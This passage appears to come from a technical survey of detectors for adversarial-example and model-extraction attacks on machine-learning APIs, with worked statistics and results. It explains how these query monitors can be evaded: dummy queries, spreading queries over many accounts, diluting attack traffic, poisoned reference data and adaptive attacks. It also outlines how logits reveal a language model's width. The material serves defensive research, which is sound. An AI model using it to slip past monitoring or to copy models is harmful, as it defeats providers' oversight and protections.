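where w is the window length. A pixel value of 120 gives 1 with a remainder of 40, so for CIFAR-10 it has a 2.5% chance of becoming 2. About 40% of the 20-value windows contain at least one raised value. Even two copies of the same image therefore differ slightly after rounding, which makes it harder for an attacker to work out how different two queries must be to avoid a match.

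Dividing by 80 instead of Blacklight's usual 50 makes more images match. Lee and colleagues accepted extra false matches at this stage because the score test can remove them later. The whole detector took about 2 milliseconds per query for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet, without a graphics card.

### Testing whether the scores are correlated

The score test takes the label of the first query in a sequence, for instance "dog", and lists the probability the model gave "dog" for each query. The provider has these probabilities even if the API returns only labels. The detector then applies the Ljung–Box test to this list, a standard test for whether the values in a series are related to the values shortly before them.

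The test starts with the correlation between each score and the one k places earlier:

rₖ = Σ (pₜ − p̄)(pₜ₋ₖ − p̄) / Σ (pₜ − p̄)²

Here pₜ is the score of query number t and p̄ is the average score. The test combines these correlations for the first h values of k, known as lags:

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ rₖ² / (n − k)

where n is the number of queries. If the scores are unrelated, Q roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with h degrees of freedom. This gives the p-value, the chance that unrelated scores would produce a Q at least this large. The detector flags the sequence if the p-value is below 0.025.

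Suppose the probability of "dog" falls from 0.94 to 0.66 over 15 queries, in steps of 0.02, and the test uses only one lag. The average is 0.80, and the squared differences from it add up to 0.112. The products of each difference and the one before it add up to 0.0896, so r₁ is 0.0896 / 0.112 = 0.8. Then Q = 15 · 17 · 0.64 / 14, or about 11.7. The p-value is about 0.0006, so the detector flags the sequence.

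Suppose the same 15 scores arrive in a different order: 0.86, 0.70, 0.82, 0.92, 0.76, 0.66, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.90, 0.94, 0.78, 0.68, 0.84, 0.72. The correlation r₁ is about −0.15, Q is 0.39 and the p-value is 0.53, so the detector doesn't flag them.

A short sequence can't provide enough evidence. Five scores that fall in equal steps have an r₁ of 0.4 and a p-value of 0.24, even though the trend is perfect.

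Lee and colleagues chose the threshold by testing sequences of 15 queries from the score-based Square Attack and sequences of random images. With a threshold of 0.01, the test detected only 52% of the attack sequences. At 0.025, it detected all of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the random-image sequences, and at 0.05 it wrongly flagged 5%.

These false positive rates are close to the thresholds because unrelated scores give a p-value below 0.025 about 2.5% of the time by chance. If a service's cameras produced 1,000 similar but harmless sequences a day, the test would flag about 25 of them. It might flag more in practice, because the detector retests a sequence as new queries join it.

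### Why an attack produces correlated scores

In the Boundary Attack, each query starts from the last image that kept the wrong label. The Square Attack keeps a change only if it brings the image closer to being misclassified. In both attacks, each query depends on earlier answers, so scores usually change little from one query to the next and drift as the attack advances.

The link is weaker in attacks that send a whole batch of queries before using any of the answers. But NES queries come in pairs that step in opposite directions, and in each pair one score usually rises about as much as the other falls. This produces a negative correlation, which the test also detects because it squares rₖ.

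The random points in a HopSkipJump batch are independent, so their scores should show little correlation. The evidence of an attack probably comes from the binary search at the start, and later from the shifts between batches. Lee and colleagues tested the first 50 queries of each attack, which favours the detector if the start is the easiest part to recognise.

### Results in mixed traffic

The main test used five attacks: the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, a version of HopSkipJump meant to avoid Blacklight, the Square Attack and SimBA. For each attack, Lee and colleagues mixed queries from 20 runs with 7,000 benign images. They ran Blacklight with its default settings and with settings tuned for accuracy on this traffic. The table gives averages over the five attacks.

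| Images | Detector | Attack queries flagged | Benign queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, default | 97% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two-phase detector | 100% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Blacklight, default | 91% | 42% |
| ImageNet | Blacklight, tuned | 54% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Two-phase detector | 100% | 6% |

The paper calls these figures true and false positive rates. They fit the definitions at the start of its experiments, where the true positive rate is the share of attack queries that the detector finds and the false positive rate is the share of benign queries that it wrongly flags. Next to the results, the paper instead defines both rates as shares of the flagged queries, but then each pair would have to add up to 100%, and they don't.

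Of the 7,000 benign images, 2,000 were stills from cameras. A detector that flagged every still and nothing else would have a false positive rate of about 29%, close to Blacklight's 31% on CIFAR-10. Its rate would be much lower on a service that receives few camera images.

The stills can't account for all of the 42% on ImageNet. Even if Blacklight flagged every still, it must also have flagged about 19% of the ordinary photographs to reach that rate. In Li and colleagues' own test on a million ImageNet photographs, it flagged 0.37%. Lee and colleagues don't explain the difference.

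The two-phase detector's 6% false positive rate on ImageNet would be far too high for a busy service, where almost all queries are benign. Lee and colleagues attribute these false positives to photographs with similar backgrounds.

The detector is also slower to react than Blacklight. On average, it identified attacks within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, so the 100% must include queries that the model had already answered. Liu and colleagues' short attack, which takes a median of 39 queries, would often finish before the detector identified it.

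### Camera stills in their original order

A real camera sends its images in order, but Lee and colleagues shuffled the benign images in the main test, including the stills. Shuffling removes any correlation over time, as in the example with the 15 scores, so it made detection easy with the score test.

A separate test kept successive stills together and used 100 sequences of 50 queries for each of four kinds of traffic. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged, first on CIFAR-10 and then on ImageNet.

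| Detector | Attacks | Unrelated images | Noisy copies of one image | Successive stills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default | 100 / 100 | 0 / 18 | 97 / 76 | 100 / 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned | 53 / 41 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Two-phase detector | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The two-phase detector found every attack and raised no false alarms. Lee and colleagues say the score test cleared the 400 sequences of noisy copies and stills. But about ten of those should have fallen below the p-value threshold by chance. The matching phase probably kept some of them from reaching the score test.

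The result also depends on the time between stills, which Lee and colleagues do not report. They expect a camera's scores to be independent from one still to the next. This is plausible for pictures taken minutes apart, but in continuous video a car may take 50 frames to drive into view, and the probability of "car" would rise steadily over those frames. Nightfall could cause a slower trend. The test therefore supports the method for some cameras but doesn't show how well it would work on ordinary video.

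### The direction of successive changes

*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) presents Gradient Watch Adversarial Detection (GWAD), a detector that uses the order of the queries but not the model's answers. GWAD subtracts each image from the next and computes the cosine of the angle between successive changes. The cosine is negative if the second change partly reverses the first.

Attacks that estimate gradients produce characteristic cosines between consecutive changes in their queries. Suppose HopSkipJump sends three test points, offset from the same image by (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). These offsets are at right angles to each other, and random offsets in a large image are almost always close to that. The change from the first point to the second is (−1, 1, 0), and the change from the second to the third is (0, −1, 1). Multiplying the two changes number by number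 and adding the results gives −1, and each change has length √2, so the cosine is −1 / 2 = −0.5. The forward and backward steps of NES give about −0.707.

The cosines for three unrelated photographs would also average about −0.5, by similar arithmetic. But some pairs of photographs differ much more than others, so these cosines vary widely, while an attack's cosines cluster tightly. GWAD therefore collects the last 256 cosines in a histogram and uses a small neural network to classify its shape.

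The network, trained on CIFAR-10, detected six attacks in at least 99.4% of checks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It detected two other attacks, which were not in its training data, in every check. It wrongly flagged 0.03% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 0.16% for Blacklight. On infrared images from aircraft, the rates were 1.29% for the network and 16.92% for Blacklight.

Successive film frames were much harder. GWAD wrongly flagged 18% of them, a modest improvement on Blacklight's 25% and PIHA's 26%. Changes between frames also follow a pattern, because people and cameras tend to move smoothly.

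GWAD needs 258 queries to fill its histogram, since each cosine involves three images. That delay is acceptable against an attack that takes thousands of queries, but most of Liu and colleagues' attacks would finish long before the histogram was full. Other customers' queries can also arrive between an attacker's queries and disturb the pattern, so Park and colleagues added a filter that first removes images unlike the recent ones.

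The histogram can also help an investigator identify which attack took place. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly identified five attacks in at least 98% of checks each, but SimBA in only 5.6%. *SEA* (2023) is a system built for this kind of forensic work, which its introduction describes as under-explored.

### Query Provenance Analysis

Query Provenance Analysis (QPA), which Li, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, treats queries as points in a graph. When a new query arrives, the detector links it to the most similar earlier query. The link's weight is their similarity, measured as the share of hash values they have in common. For colour images, the hashes come from PIHA.

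The detector draws no line if the similarity is too low. To set this limit, it compares 1,000 benign images with one another and takes the 90th percentile of their similarities. These images also stay in the graph as starting points, so that harmless queries are less likely to join into one large group.

Each connected group has an anomaly score, which is the sum of its line weights. Two identical copies of a photograph have one line with a weight of 1, so their score is 1. A group of 15 attack queries has 14 lines, and if each has a weight of 0.6, the score is 8.4. The attack group scores higher because it has more lines, even though its queries are less alike than the copies. Averaging the weights instead of adding them would rank the copies higher.

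The detector then uses Grubbs's test to look for groups with unusually high scores. The test compares

G = (highest score − average score) / standard deviation

with a limit that depends on the number of groups. Suppose nine groups have scores of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, and a tenth has a score of 22. The average is 4 and the standard deviation is about 6.4, so G is 18 / 6.4, or about 2.8. The limit for ten groups at QPA's 1% significance level is 2.41, so the tenth group is an outlier. (The paper prints this comparison the wrong way round.) The detector repeats the test until it finds no more outliers.

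Harmless groups can also grow large, so a neural network analyzes the shape of each outlier with more than 15 queries. HopSkipJump's successive batches, for instance, look like a chain of clusters in the graph, while benign images tend to connect more randomly.

In tests with HopSkipJump, removing the network raised the average false positive rate from almost zero to 5.3% per query. Without the minimum similarity for drawing a line, the detector failed completely on ImageNet.

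Li, Zhang and colleagues tested QPA with six attacks on four image collections: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and portraits of celebrities. Attacks made up 1% of the queries. PIHA needs colour images, so its averages leave out the digits.

| Detector | Detection coverage | Share of alarms that are real | False positive rate per query | Average queries to first detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
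| Blacklight | 71% | 77% | 0.77% | 5.1 |
| PIHA | 77% | 81% | 0.17% | 5.0 |
| QPA | 96% | 98% | 0.04% | 20.2 |

The gap in false positives between Blacklight and QPA is smaller than it looks. Blacklight wrongly flagged 13% of benign queries in one test on digits, but about 0.07% on average in the other 23 tests. On CIFAR-10, QPA's rate of about 0.11% was roughly twice Blacklight's.

The improvement in coverage is more convincing. On ImageNet, Blacklight flagged only 3% of the Boundary Attack's queries and 5% of SurFree's, while QPA flagged 99% of each. Blacklight did much better against these attacks in its original tests, where they had to produce a particular wrong label. Here, any wrong label was enough, which may explain part of the difference.

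If only one query in 100,000 belonged to an attack, as in the Facebook example, about 2% of QPA's alarms would be real.

QPA also did much better on video. Li, Zhang and colleagues sent frames from 100 randomly chosen YouTube videos and repeated the test ten times. QPA wrongly flagged 0.23% of the frames, compared with 31.68% for Blacklight and 23.66% for PIHA. Blacklight's developers had measured a false-positive rate of only 1.74% on celebrity videos. They had removed exact duplicates, but that would explain only a small part of the gap, so the choice of videos or settings must also matter.

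Like the two-phase detector, QPA must collect several queries before it can detect an attack. It examines only groups of more than 15 queries, and Li, Zhang and colleagues found that some attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded within ten queries. Attacks that adjusted to QPA's rejections succeeded 4% of the time on average, far less often than against Blacklight or PIHA.

### Counting near ties

An older method, which Lee and colleagues call Boundary Detection, uses only the model's answers. Close to the decision boundary, the two most likely classes have almost the same probability. If a model gives an image a 41% chance of being a dog and a 40% chance of being a wolf, the image is probably near the boundary. The method flags accounts that send many such images.

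This check needs little memory or compute because the provider doesn't have to store or compare images. It can also work when the images look nothing alike, if enough of them fall near the decision boundary.

Lee and colleagues object that the warning may come too late, because an attacker who has reached the boundary is close to success and could continue from another account. This is a good objection for attacks that start from a correctly classified image and move gradually towards the boundary, but a weaker one for HopSkipJump, which sends most of its queries near the boundary. Lee and colleagues didn't include the check in their experiments, so their results don't show whether it would have reacted earlier or later than their own detector.

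### Honest customers who look like attackers

The methods need different records, and different kinds of honest use could set them off.

| Signal | What the provider has to record | Queries needed | Honest use that could imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated scores | Sequences of similar images, with the model's scores | 15 | Retaking a photograph until an app recognises it |
| Direction of changes | Images in the order they arrived | 258 | Film frames, or random noise added to one image |
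| Query graph | A hash of each image and its closest earlier match | More than 15 | Uploading many versions of one design |
| Near ties | The two highest probabilities for each query | Depends on the provider's limit | Blurred photographs, or ones that show two objects |

A customer who retakes a photograph is the hardest case for the score test. Someone who wants an app to identify a plant may move closer, check the answer and try again. As in an attack, the photographs are similar, the scores rise and each attempt depends on the last answer. Few people would take 15 photographs of one plant, but a program that adjusts a camera's focus or lighting might.

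The near-tie check also depends on the model. Some classifiers choose between many similar classes, such as breeds of dog, so even a clear photograph can produce a near tie. A provider would need to set a separate limit for each model, and perhaps for each type of customer.

Combining signals could remove some false alarms. A developer who tests a model on noisy copies of one photograph would produce the same angles as HopSkipJump, but the scores should show no correlation over time. A provider that required both signals would not flag this developer, but it would have to wait for 258 queries and might miss attacks whose batches have uncorrelated scores.

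No combination of signals would distinguish an attacker from a customer who runs real attacks for a legitimate reason, such as checking whether a model is robust enough to buy. Their queries would be the same, so the customer would have to tell the provider about the test.

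## Testing batches of traffic for attempts to copy the model

The detectors described so far look for near-copies because a query-based attack keeps submitting variations of the same image. An attacker who wants to copy the whole model instead sends varied inputs and trains on the answers, because the copy should agree with the original on many kinds of input. These queries don't need to resemble one another, and each can be an ordinary photograph or question, so Blacklight would have little to match.

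A batch of queries may look odd even when each query could be innocent. If a customer of a traffic-sign classifier sends one picture of a dog, it's probably a mistake, but a thousand pictures of animals, furniture and food are hard to explain. A detector for model copying therefore judges many queries together and flags an account or a batch of traffic.

Missing an attempt to copy the model harms the provider more than missing the attacks in earlier sections. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) point out in *PRADA* that a copy can replace the paid service as well as supply gradients for adversarial examples.

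### How PRADA tests distances

Juuti and colleagues designed their detector, PRADA, mainly to catch attackers who have few genuine images and generate the rest. In Papernot and colleagues' method, the attacker trains a first copy of the model on a small set of genuine images. Each further round doubles the set by adding an altered version of every image, made by moving each pixel a fixed step in the direction given by the copy's gradient.

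An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. If the fixed step changes each pixel by 10% of its range, the new image is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 away from the original, provided no pixel reaches the end of its range. The distances between altered images and their originals therefore cluster at 2.8, whereas the distances between genuine digits vary.

PRADA looks for such pile-ups in each account's queries:

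1. It sends the new query to the model and notes the predicted class.
2. It measures the distance from the new query to each stored query from the same account and class, and records the smallest.
3. It stores the new query for later comparisons only if that distance is above a limit, which it adjusts for each class.
4. Once it has recorded more than 100 distances for the account, it sets aside extreme values and tests whether the rest follow a bell curve.
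5. It raises an alarm if they fit the curve too poorly.

The test in the fourth step is the Shapiro–Wilk test, which computes

W = (Σ aᵢ · dᵢ)² / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²

Here the dᵢ are the distances in order of size, d̄ is their average, and the aᵢ are constants that depend on how values from a bell curve are typically spaced. W is close to 1 if the distances fit a bell curve and lower if they don't.

With three distances, the constants are −0.707, 0 and 0.707. Distances of 4, 5 and 6 give W = 2 / 2 = 1. Distances of 2.8, 2.8 and 5 give W = 2.42 / 3.23 = 0.75, the lowest value possible with three distances. If the alarm triggered at values below 0.95, it would flag the second account.

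Juuti and colleagues expect queries from honest users to pass PRADA's test because the distance between two random points in a box nearly follows a bell curve. The argument is loose because PRADA records the smallest of many distances, not the distance between a random pair. The case for PRADA therefore depends on how well it works on real images.

### PRADA's results on images

Juuti and colleagues ran the tests on a classifier for handwritten digits and another for traffic signs. They simulated honest customers who sent 6,000 images each, and counted each chunk of 50 queries that contained an alarm as a false positive. They also ran two attacks of their own, T-RND and COLOR, and two published ones, by Papernot and colleagues and by Tramèr and colleagues.

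| Task and threshold for W | Benign chunks flagged | Queries before Tramèr attack detected | Papernot | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tested |
| Signs, 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out image sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

PRADA usually caught an attack soon after the attacker switched from starting images to generated ones. The Papernot attack had sent only 120 of its 1,600 queries on digits when PRADA caught it. The Tramèr attack had sent more than half of its 10,000, but it was slow to produce a useful copy.

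PRADA missed T-RND on traffic signs at the two lower thresholds because the attack's generated images were farther apart, and the distances between them happened to resemble those between genuine signs. At a threshold of 0.94, PRADA detected the attack but also raised many false alarms on sequences of 30 pictures of one sign, such as a car might take as it approaches. Juuti and colleagues concede that PRADA may not be reliable enough for every service.

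As with rates per query, a low false alarm rate per chunk can affect many customers. Each simulated customer sent 120 chunks, so at a rate of 0.6%, about half of the customers would trigger at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent.

PRADA is also easier to evade with dummy queries than the 2019 detector of Chen and colleagues, which ignores unrelated pictures. PRADA's test uses nearly every distance, so dummy queries at suitable distances can fill the gaps around a cluster of distances and restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues calculated that an attacker who knew the threshold would need three to ten times as many dummy queries as attack queries, assuming the attacker could find images at the required distances. Several simple ways of making such images failed, so the number of queries needed may be higher.

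For small models, the extra queries are affordable. The Papernot attack on digits would need 14,274 dummy queries on top of its 1,600 real ones. At $2.40 per thousand queries, which Ilyas and colleagues quoted in 2018, the total would rise from about $4 to $38.

An attacker can also divide the queries among accounts. In tests by Li and colleagues, PRADA needed 111 to 115 queries to detect a query-based attack, and the model had answered most of them. With all accounts pooled and a million queries stored, the check took about 68 times as long as the classifier itself, and accuracy fell because one attacker's queries hardly changed the overall distribution.

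PRADA's most serious gap is with attackers who use only existing images. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, note that PRADA can't detect copying with natural photographs from outside the model's task, which they consider the most potent kind of attack. *D-ADD* (2025) tested this by querying a digit classifier with pictures of clothes, and a CIFAR-10 classifier with photographs from a related collection that has different classes. PRADA was insensitive to both. It checks only how an account's queries relate to one another, and photographs unrelated to the model's task can be as varied as relevant ones.

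### Counting similar pairs

SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner proposed in 2021, also compares an account's queries with one another, but it counts similar pairs instead of using the bell-curve test. Like the 2019 detector, it uses an encoder. Two queries count as a similar pair if their encodings are closer than a set limit, and SEAT treats an account with too many such pairs as an attacker's. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) explains that the encoder goes through adversarial training, which means it is trained on inputs designed to fool it.

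Suppose an account has sent 100 genuine images and one altered version of each. The 200 images form 19,900 pairs, and 100 of those pairs contain an altered image and its original. Two hundred varied photographs from an honest customer might contain one or two similar pairs, or none. Unlike PRADA's test, the number of similar pairs can't fall when the attacker adds unrelated images.

SEAT counts a pair of queries only if both come from the same account, so the natural measure of its strength is how many accounts an attacker has to open. Hooda and colleagues report that it can force an attacker to open as many as 65 to steal a single model. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.05% of benign accounts were wrongly flagged across 13 sets of images, and that attackers who adapted to the detector needed 3.8 to 16 times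 as many accounts.

At $5 per account, 65 accounts would cost $325, which might deter a student but is unlikely to deter a company that wants a competitor's model. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) cites an Anthropic report of copying that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

### Comparing queries with normal use

To catch an attacker who sends varied natural images, the provider can compare the account's queries with the images the model was trained on. VarDetect, a detector built by Pal and colleagues, does this with each user's latest 100 queries. An encoder first maps training images to one region and noisy, distorted versions of them to another. The distorted versions serve as examples of abnormal input, so the detector needs no data from real attacks.

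VarDetect then measures how far the user's images are from the training images as a group. In tests on images of clothes, house numbers and traffic signs, one threshold separated honest users from attackers who sent random pixels, altered images, or natural photographs from outside the task. The natural photographs were the hardest to distinguish from honest queries. VarDetect also accepted honest users whose images showed related classes the model had never learned, such as unfamiliar traffic signs.

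*FDINet* (2023) similarly measures how an account's queries deviate from the training data. Queries produced by the same copying strategy deviate in similar ways, which could help a provider link accounts that work together.

A general language model has no such narrow task. People ask it about medicine, law and football, so a provider can't easily compare an account's queries with the training data. In a June 2026 paper, Liu, Guo and Dong instead compare incoming traffic with the service's past traffic. Their detector works on a batch of queries, which they call a window. A window normally contains 1,500 queries and can come from one account, several accounts or the whole service.

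The detector processes each window in four steps:

1. A small language model, the encoder, turns every query into an embedding.
2. The detector draws 20 reference windows of the same size from past traffic that the provider believes to be benign.
3. It computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the incoming window and each reference window, and averages the 20 results.
4. It flags the window if the average is above a threshold.

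The MMD, the same measure that VarDetect uses, rests on a similarity score for pairs of queries:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The score is 1 if two embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls, and the detector averages over four values of it. Squared MMD is then

MMD² = average k within the incoming window + average k within the reference window − 2 · average k between the two windows

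The averages within a window leave out each query's similarity to itself.

Suppose each window contains only two queries. The two incoming queries have a similarity of 0.8, and the two reference queries have a similarity of 0.6. Comparing each incoming query with each reference query gives four similarities, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which average 0.3. MMD² is 0.8 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.8, so the windows differ a lot. If the four similarities had averaged 0.7, MMD² would have been 0, because queries from different windows would have been as similar, on average, as queries from the same window.

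To set the threshold, the detector compares pairs of benign windows 1,000 times and takes the 95th percentile of the results. It needs no examples of attacks. The full process took about 1.3 seconds per window in one test, or less than a millisecond per query.

### Results on language-model traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on 14 pairs of attack queries and normal queries. The attack queries came from four published copying methods and included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text based on Wikipedia. The normal queries included film reviews, news articles and medical questions people had asked ChatGPT. Some windows contained only one kind of query, and others mixed the two to imitate an attacker who hides among normal traffic.

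The researchers adapted PRADA and SEAT to use the same embeddings and windows. They also included a Mahalanobis detector, which scores each query by its distance from the centre of normal traffic, adjusted for how widely that traffic spreads in each direction. The table shows the share of windows each method flagged.

| Method | Benign windows | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
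| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis did better than MMD when attacks made up 5% of the traffic, but it flagged one benign window in seven. The table doesn't show which method would do best if all had the same false positive rate.

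The adapted PRADA sometimes flagged fewer windows as the share of attack queries rose. In one test with film reviews, it flagged 36% of the windows that were half attack queries and none of those made up entirely of them. The attack queries alone were probably about as regular as the reviews alone, so only a mixture looked unusual.

SEAT originally flagged unusually high numbers of similar query pairs, but some copying methods for text produce fewer such pairs than honest users do. Changing the adapted version to flag unusually low counts as well raised its average detection rate across the five attack shares from 34% to 78%.

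Without such adaptations, both older methods failed to distinguish attacks from benign traffic on text. PRADA flagged 51.6% of benign streams and 49.0% of attack streams, while SEAT flagged 14.3% and 15.0%. These results matter because other defences depend on detection. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), which changes a language model's answers for suspected copiers, assumes that a separate detector has already identified them. It cites PRADA's paper for the idea of using the query distribution to do so.

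### Why diluted attacks are hard to see

MMD can be understood as the distance between the average positions of two windows in an abstract space. If a share ρ of the incoming window comes from the attacker, the window's average moves only that fraction of the way from normal traffic to attack traffic. Squaring the distance gives

MMD² for a mixed window = ρ² · MMD² for a pure attack window

apart from random error. If a pure attack window scores 0.8, a window with 25% attack queries scores about 0.05, one with 10% scores 0.008 and one with 5% scores 0.002. Halving the attacker's share cuts the signal to a quarter.

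The random error shrinks in proportion to the number of queries in the window, so detecting half the attack share requires a window about four times as large. In a test on five of the 14 pairs, with a 5% attack share, the detector flagged 1.2% of 100-query windows and 74.4% of 1,500-query windows.

The difficulty of detection also depends on the subject. With a 5% share, the detector flagged every window in two of the 14 pairs but only 4% of windows in two others. In the hard cases, the attacker sent text from Wikipedia and the normal queries were reading-comprehension questions also based on Wikipedia articles.

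Testing all of a large service's traffic together would reveal only very large attacks. If a service received 300 million queries a day, an attacker who sent 100,000 of them would account for about 0.03%, far below the 5% at which the detector struggled. Testing accounts separately or in small groups makes an attacker's queries a larger share of each batch, but the provider must then know which accounts belong together.

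### Why the false positive rate was below 5%

A threshold at the 95th percentile would normally flag about 5% of benign windows. Liu, Guo and Dong measured 0.3%, or about 6 of 2,100 windows. Their rate was lower because they set the threshold using single comparisons but scored each incoming window by the average of 20 comparisons.

For large windows, about a quarter of the variance of the random error in a single comparison comes from the incoming window, a quarter from the reference window and half from the comparison between them. Averaging over 20 reference windows leaves the incoming window's part unchanged but divides the rest by 20. The variance falls to 0.25 + 0.75 / 20, or about 29% of its original value, and the typical error falls to about 54%.

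On a bell curve, the 95th percentile is 1.64 standard deviations above the average. When the standard deviation shrinks to 54% of its original value, the same threshold is about 3.1 standard deviations above the average, so only about 0.1% of benign windows should exceed it. The measured rate is slightly higher, perhaps because real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly.

A test with fewer reference windows supports this explanation. With one reference window, the detector flagged 5.3% of benign windows, and with five it flagged 0.3%. Averaging barely affected attack detection, because it reduces random error without reducing the real difference between attack and benign traffic.

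The 0.3% false alarm rate applies to windows of 1,500 queries, not to individual queries. A service with 300 million queries a day would fill 200,000 windows and get about 600 false alarms. A detector that flags 0.1% of individual queries would produce far more, about 300,000, but each window alarm leaves an investigator with 1,500 queries and doesn't identify which ones caused it.

### Contaminated records and changing customers

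The detector assumes the provider's past traffic is benign. If an attacker has been active unnoticed for months, the reference windows also contain attack queries. Liu, Guo and Dong tested this case by adding attack queries to the reference data and setting the threshold again.

| Attack queries in the reference data | Benign windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack queries flagged | Windows with 10% flagged |
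|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The figures follow from the formula for diluted attacks. If attack queries make up a share ρ of a window and a share c of the reference data, the score depends only on (ρ − c)², the squared gap between the two shares. The detector flagged 57% to 63% of windows when the gap was 5 percentage points, at least 90% when it was 10 points, and about 1% or less when there was no gap. With 5% contamination, it therefore flags most clean windows and misses nearly all windows that contain 5% attack queries. It still caught every pure attack window at all contamination levels.

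Legitimate changes in use should have a similar effect. If a new group of customers made up 5% of the traffic, and their queries differed from earlier ones as much as an attacker's do, the detector would probably flag more than half of all windows. Liu, Guo and Dong didn't test this, but they warn that a fixed set of reference data can become outdated, and they recommend regular recalibration.

A provider that recalibrates by quickly adding recent traffic may include a slow attacker's queries, while one that waits will get more false alarms as its customers change. One proposal is to start from trusted data and control what is added later, but this helps only if someone can tell which recent traffic is benign.

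*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, published in October 2026, reached a similar conclusion with a monitor tested on real chat traffic. The monitor caught simple attempts to spread copying over many accounts, but it did so by detecting a coordinated shift in topic, and a customer who benchmarks a model from ten accounts produces the same pattern. The paper describes query monitoring as a filter that can stop some copying but not all of it.

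### Attackers who adapt to the MMD test

Liu, Guo and Dong also tested two attacks that took the detector into account. The target was a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative.

| Attack | Windows with 5% attack queries flagged | Windows with 10% or more flagged | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 100% | 76.4% |
| First adapted version | 70% | 100% | 67.4% |
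| Second adapted version | 78% | 100% | 67.1% |

Both adapted attacks were somewhat harder to detect at a 5% share, but they produced worse copies. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy on this task, so a fall from 76% to 67% removes about a third of the copy's advantage over guessing.

This penalty arises because the useful queries differed from normal traffic. If an attacker's useful queries resembled those of honest customers, the attacker would lose little by adapting, and a test of the query distribution would detect little. Liu, Guo and Dong tried only these two adaptations on one task. They describe the detector as a baseline for monitoring, not a complete defence against attackers who know how it works.

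## Probing language-model APIs

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step of its answer, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one token. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens.

An attacker can probe a language model by replacing one token in the input, such as "free", and comparing the answers. This is the closest equivalent to estimating a gradient by making small changes to a numerical input, which isn't possible with text because tokens are discrete.

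### Comparing near-identical prompts

Suppose a company asks a language model to label emails "spam" or "safe". Changing "free" to "complimentary" in one email lowers the probability of "spam" from 0.91 to 0.84. This measures the effect of one swap and reveals little about any other. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token email has about two million variants that differ in a single token.

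Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These are the language-model equivalent of score access, because an attacker can use them to measure the drop from 0.91 to 0.84 with one query per version of the email. Without them, the attacker sees only the word "spam" or "safe" and has to repeat each query many times to estimate the drop. If the model picks words at random according to their probabilities, 100 repeats per version give a difference that is typically off by about 5 percentage points, so a measured drop of 7 points could be chance. A thousand repeats per version reduce the error to about 1.5 points.

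In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain why earlier methods for recovering a network's exact weights fail on commercial language models. Those methods approximated gradients with finite differences, which is impractical when the inputs are tokens. They were also designed for a simple type of network, while language models are far larger and contain parts the methods can't handle. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues' own attack doesn't use gradients and starts from the model's last layer.

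### How scores reveal a model's width

Just before choosing a token, the model holds a list of numbers, h, called its hidden state. The length of this list is the model's width. The last layer multiplies h by W, a table of weights with one row per token:

z = W · h

The result z contains one score, or logit, for each token, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities. In one version of Meta's LLaMA, h has 4,096 entries and z has 32,000. The model computes all 32,000 scores from 4,096 numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently.

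The next table shows a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two. The attacker sees only the logits.

| Token | Row of W (secret) | Logit for prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Logit for prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Logit for prompt 3, h = (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The third column of logits is twice the first minus the second. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, because each hidden state has only two numbers. The rank of a table is the largest number of columns you can choose so that none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is two, the same as the width. The rank cannot exceed the width, and with enough varied prompts they are almost always equal.

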